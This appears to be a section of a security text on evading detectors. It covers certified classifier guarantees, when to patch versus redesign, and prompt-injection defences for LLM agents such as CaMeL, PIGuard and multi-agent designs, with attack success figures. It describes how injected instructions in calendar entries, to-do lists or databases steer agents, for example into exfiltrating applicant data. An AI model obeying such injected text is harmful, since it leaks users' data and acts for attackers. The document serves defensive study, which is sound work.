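A guarantee may also cover too much. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" becomes a dangerous request without its last word. Any detector that blocks the shorter request, and is guaranteed to keep blocking it after any one word is added, must block the longer one too. A better algorithm can't avoid this, because the guarantee covers additions that make the request harmless. Kumar and colleagues' low false-positive rates are encouraging, but they were measured on harmless requests that ChatGPT wrote, and ordinary users' harmless requests may more closely resemble dangerous ones.

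Guarantees about a model's internal numbers are harder still to relate to real attacks. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, examined three classifiers of toxic text that they had trained themselves. Just before its final decision, such a classifier represents a text as a list of numbers called activations. Kezins and colleagues drew a box around the activations of 10,000 harmful texts and calculated the lowest score inside it:

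z = Σ min(wᵢ × lᵢ, wᵢ × uᵢ) + b

Here lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits of the box for activation i, wᵢ is its weight and b is the bias. The calculation is exact and very fast. If the lowest score is above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box.

None of the classifiers passed, but the lowest-scoring point is a corner of the box, where there may be no text. Suppose two harmful texts have activations (0.2, 0.1) and (1, 0.9), the weights are 2 and −1, and the bias is zero. The texts score 0.3 and 1.1, so a threshold of zero catches both. The corner (0.2, 0.9) scores −0.5, although neither text is near it. Kezins and colleagues rotated the boxes to fit the data more closely, which reduces the empty space but doesn't remove it. They could not convert the failing points back into text.

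Even if the largest classifier, based on Llama 3.1, had passed, a guarantee for a single box would have left out most harmful texts, because the box contained only 23% of those not used to draw it. Kezins and colleagues also fitted smoother probability distributions to the activations. At the threshold that best balanced missed attacks and false alarms, the certified coverage was 90% for the classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for Llama 3.1 and 55% for BERT. Defenders can use these figures to compare classifiers, but the figures describe a model of harmful text, and an attacker can write text that the model doesn't represent.

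Defenders can reduce the mismatch by defining the permitted changes in terms of what the attacker edits. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) does this for PDF files, whose contents form a tree of objects. It notes that earlier attempts to retrain on altered files had drastically increased false alarms. It therefore measures changes by a distance between trees and guarantees resistance only within a small distance, which keeps false alarms low but still makes the attacker do more work.

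## Choosing between a quick fix, a redesign and other safeguards

After an evasion, a defender can often deploy a patch the same day, while a redesign may take months. The patch is worth using if it prevents more harm than its false alarms cause, and this balance changes as attackers adapt. Where a single missed attack could be disastrous, the defender has to limit what an attack can do once it gets through, as well as improve detection.

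### The case for patching

Many attackers don't adapt. They try the same public tool or copied text on thousands of sites and move on when it fails. A rule that matches the tool's payload will stop them for as long as they keep using it.

A patch may also keep some of its value against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. It compared a fixed standard attack with attacks that a language model rewrote over six rounds, with only each version's success rate as feedback. One of the simplest defences reminds the agent of the user's request. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, the reminder cut the success rate of the rewritten attacks from 52.4% to 40.4%, and the agent completed no fewer of its ordinary tasks. That is still poor security,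 but the reminder is only a few words long.

Adapting takes attackers time and can expose them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so a defender who logs failed actions may notice an attack early. A patch that makes the first few attempts fail gives the defender more failed attempts to notice.

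Some caps are also sound in themselves. In the Domain Name System, which turns names such as "example.com" into numerical addresses, each part of a name can be at most 63 bytes long. A detector that rejects longer parts blocks nothing that correct software would send, and it stops any attack that depends on an over-long part. The cap doesn't stop attacks that keep each part within 63 bytes, but there is no reason ever to remove it.

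### The case against relying on patches

Spam filtering shows how each patch can prompt a new evasion. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), spammers began putting their messages into images in 2005 to get past filters that read only text. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracted the text. Spammers then added random noise to the images, so they resembled the distorted letters that websites use to keep out spam programs. Defenders next trained classifiers on the visual properties of the images. Image spam has since declined, and these countermeasures may well have helped, but spammers kept finding other tricks.

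Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race, because each side waits for the other's move and responds to it. In proactive security, the designer works out who might attack the system, simulates their attacks, develops countermeasures where necessary, and repeats the process before deploying the system. This can prevent attacks that nobody has yet tried. But simulated attacks find only some of the payloads that evade a detector, which is the main argument for also seeking a certified guarantee.

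Patches can also interfere with one another. Suppose a defender caps a form field at 200 bytes and later adds a step that decodes the field before scoring it, while the cap still counts the encoded bytes. A harmless Russian entry of 40 letters is 80 bytes, but web encoding can turn each byte into three characters, such as "%D0", so the entry arrives as 240 bytes and the cap blocks it. If the defender raises the cap to 600, an attacker who writes in plain English has three times as much room for padding. The Cloudflare outage also began with a supporting tool that didn't work with a new size limit.

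False alarms accumulate too. Five patches that each flag 0.1% of harmless payloads will together flag nearly 0.5% if they rarely flag the same ones.

A false alarm can stop an agent from finishing its task. *AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark that Liu and colleagues also used, has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, under attack on this benchmark, completed 32.0% of its tasks with a prompt-injection detector and 60.9% without one. Repeating the user's request instead raised the figure to 69.9%. No defence could have reached 100%, because in some tests the attack overwrote information that the task required, such as the details of a bill.

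A patch can also make defenders overconfident if they test it only against standard attacks. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise prompt injections, stopped every standard attack on all five models that Ma and colleagues tested. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded 28.0% of the time with the filter, down from 52.4% without it.

A filter can look effective because the model it protects already resists the attack. Without any defence, the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, so almost any filter would have appeared to work. A defender should always run the same test with the filter turned off.

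### A procedure for deciding

Four estimates are usually enough to decide whether to use a patch, start a redesign, or do both:

1. Estimate the harm from one missed attack. An unwanted advertisement costs the recipient a few seconds, while a successful exploit may give the attacker control of a server.
2. Find out whether attackers can send queries, see the results and adapt. If they can, assume that the patch will lose much of its effect, and estimate how soon.
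3. Estimate how long a redesign would take, including the time to test it and train it on current traffic.
4. Measure the patch's false alarms on recent harmless traffic, and work out what each one costs in staff time, lost business or unfinished tasks.

For example, if a site receives 1,000,000 harmless payloads a day and a proposed patch would wrongly flag 0.1% of them, the patch would add 1,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, checking them would take more than 33 hours a day, or the full-time work of at least four people.

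A patch's benefit depends on whether attackers have adapted to it. Suppose 200 malicious payloads a day currently get past the detector. The patch stops 90% of them at first, but only 10% of those from attackers who have adapted.

| Stage | Attacks stopped a day | False alarms a day | False alarms per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attackers adapt | 180 | 1,000 | 5.6 |
| After half have adapted | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
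| After all have adapted | 20 | 1,000 | 50 |

The defender can compare these figures with the harm from a missed attack. If F is the number of false alarms a day, c is the cost of each, A is the number of attacks a day and s is the share that the patch stops, the patch is worth keeping while the harm from one miss is greater than

F × c / (A × s)

At $3 per false alarm, this costs about $17 before attackers adapt and $150 after they all have. A patch against ordinary spam would fail this test from the start. A patch against fraudulent payments that average $2,000 would pass it even after all attackers had adapted, although a better detector would probably still be cheaper.

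This calculation treats every blocked payload as harm avoided. That is reasonable for spam, where each message does a little damage, but too optimistic for break-ins, because an attacker who fails can try again and needs to succeed only once.

Before rejecting a patch for its false alarms, the defender should check whether it can apply to less traffic. If the attack works only against one form, and that form receives 2% of harmless payloads, limiting the patch to that form would cut false alarms from 1,000 a day to about 20 and still stop just as many attacks on the form.

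The patch has to last until the redesign is ready. If the redesign takes 60 days and all the attackers adapt after 14, the patch stops 2,520 attacks in the first two weeks and raises 14,000 false alarms. Over the remaining 46 days it stops only 920 attacks and raises 46,000 false alarms. A patch that is worth having in the first week can therefore stop being worth keeping by the fourth, so it makes sense to set a review date in advance.

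If a miss would be serious and the redesign will take months, the defender may have to turn off the vulnerable feature or restrict who can use it. A patch may be all the site ever needs if a miss does little harm and few attackers adapt. Certified filters can be slow or less accurate, so the defender has to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of a redesign too.

### An owner, an expiry date and a retest

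Every emergency patch should have an owner, an expiry date and a plan for retesting. The owner is a named person who handles complaints about the patch and has the authority to change or remove it. Without an owner, the patch may stay for years because nobody remembers what it was for or wants to be responsible for deleting it.

The expiry date should be no later than the day the defender expects attackers to have adapted, which is day 14 in the example. The patch should not turn itself off on that date, since the original attack might still be common. A reminder a few days earlier gives the owner time to renew, replace or remove the patch. A cap that enforces a real protocol limit doesn't need an expiry date, but someone should check it if the protocol changes.

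For the retest, a tester who knows how the patch works should attack it again. The owner should also set the patch to log matches without blocking them, leave the other rules running as usual, and count the attacks that only this patch catches. If the main detector has improved, the patch may now produce only false alarms. A change to the application, the detector or another patch is a good reason to retest early.

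### When the classifier should not be the last barrier

If one miss could cause serious harm and attackers can keep trying, the defender needs controls that still work after the classifier fails. Both conditions often hold when the text goes to an agent that can send email, make payments or delete files.

David C explains why this matters particularly for prompt injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters text that a database runs as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it processes both instructions and data as text to continue. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that other people can always trick into acting for them, and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete solution.

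He therefore recommends putting more effort into fixed rules about what the system can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

One recommended rule, from a discussion between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to those of that person. A company wouldn't let a stranger read its customer records, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't have access to them either. If software outside the model enforces the rule, a successful injection gives the stranger no new access. The recommendation doesn't include measurements of how many useful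 tasks the rule would prevent.

Filters are especially weak when a user lets the text an agent reads determine what it does. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything, such as changing the user's address to a particular one, with requests that leave the choice of action open, such as doing all the tasks on an online to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified cases and 54.2% of the open-ended ones, though there were only 24 open-ended cases. The difference makes sense because a malicious instruction doesn't look out of place on a to-do list.

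### Design patterns for agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to restrict an agent, based on the principle that untrusted text the agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think filters make attacks harder but can't guarantee that they fail, and they doubt that today's language models can support a secure general-purpose agent.

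| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice through a manipulated request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document wrongly accepted or rejected |
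| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Change the text that the second model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the untrusted text | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence earlier steps, such as a database search |

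The patterns differ in how much they restrict ordinary work. An email assistant loses little by planning ahead, because the contents of an email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. An assistant that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can't decide whether it needs a second search if it can't see the results of the first.

A fixed plan can also permit too much. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive. Asking the user to confirm each action would help if the user checked carefully, but people who approve many actions get tired and approve unsafe ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss these drawbacks through ten case studies and don't measure them on a benchmark.

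### CaMeL and its cost in completed tasks

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program. A second model, which has no tools, processes any untrusted text. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

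Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to John Doe. The program reads the calendar, has the second model format the entries, and emails the result to John. A malicious calendar entry could change the text of the email, but it couldn't add another recipient or make the agent delete a file, because the program contains no such step. Untrusted text may determine which branch of the program runs, but only among those the planning model wrote in advance. The security policies cover the data and can, for instance, stop private information from going to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

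The guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the attack, but the agent can no longer change its plan in response to what it reads. Ma and colleagues measured the effect on 57 AgentDojo tasks. In the next table, "tasks" is the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, and "attacks" is the share of adapted attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence: tasks / attacks | PIGuard: tasks / attacks | CaMeL: tasks / attacks |
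|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 43.9% / 28.0% | 26.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 47.4% / 5.1% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 34.7% | 33.3% / 4.6% | 28.1% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% / 16.5% | 45.6% / 10.5% | 38.6% / 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 47.4% / 0.8% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

CaMeL gave far better protection than the PIGuard filter, but it reduced task completion by 25 to 51 percentage points. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed fewer tasks with PIGuard than with CaMeL and was still easier to attack. With Claude Haiku 4.5, PIGuard reduced task completion by 23 points and successful attacks by only one point, which would be hard to justify unless each attack did a great deal of harm. Each result comes from a single run, and one task accounts for almost two points, so small differences in the table mean little.

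The few successful attacks on CaMeL were all in the travel tasks, possibly because a false hotel review can affect which hotel the agent chooses without adding a step to its program. CaMeL's guarantee covers the actions the agent can take and doesn't ensure that the agent's sources are truthful.

Two less restrictive designs did well on these tasks. Progent limits which tools an agent can use for a given request, and ROPE allows a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it comes from the user. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 63.2% of its tasks under Progent, and adapted attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time. Under ROPE, those figures were 59.6% and 4.4%. But on AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and more varied, Progent reduced completion from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE reduced it only to 43.3%. Some of the researchers who tested ROPE had also designed it, so an independent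 test would be useful.

### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that it can fail when several protected agents work together. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetches the applicants' details from a database, and another sends messages. The database contains an attacker's instruction to email the details to an outside address.

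The coordinating agent and the database agent both treat the instruction as untrusted data, so their programs don't change. But the coordinating agent then includes the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats everything in the request as coming from its user. The messaging agent reads the attacker's instruction and adds the email to its program, so the attack works even though each agent has followed its own rules.

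To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues split each request between agents into two parts. One contains instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything from a tool's output from entering it. The other contains data hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. They tested this design, called multi-CaMeL, with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separately protected agents had crossed from one agent's data into another's instructions.

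The averages combine very different results for different models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 but never with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since stronger attacks that adapt to the model might succeed.

On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. More capable models seem to be better at writing a working program before seeing the data. None of these tests used security policies, so a defender who also needs to control where private data goes should expect a different, and probably larger, loss.
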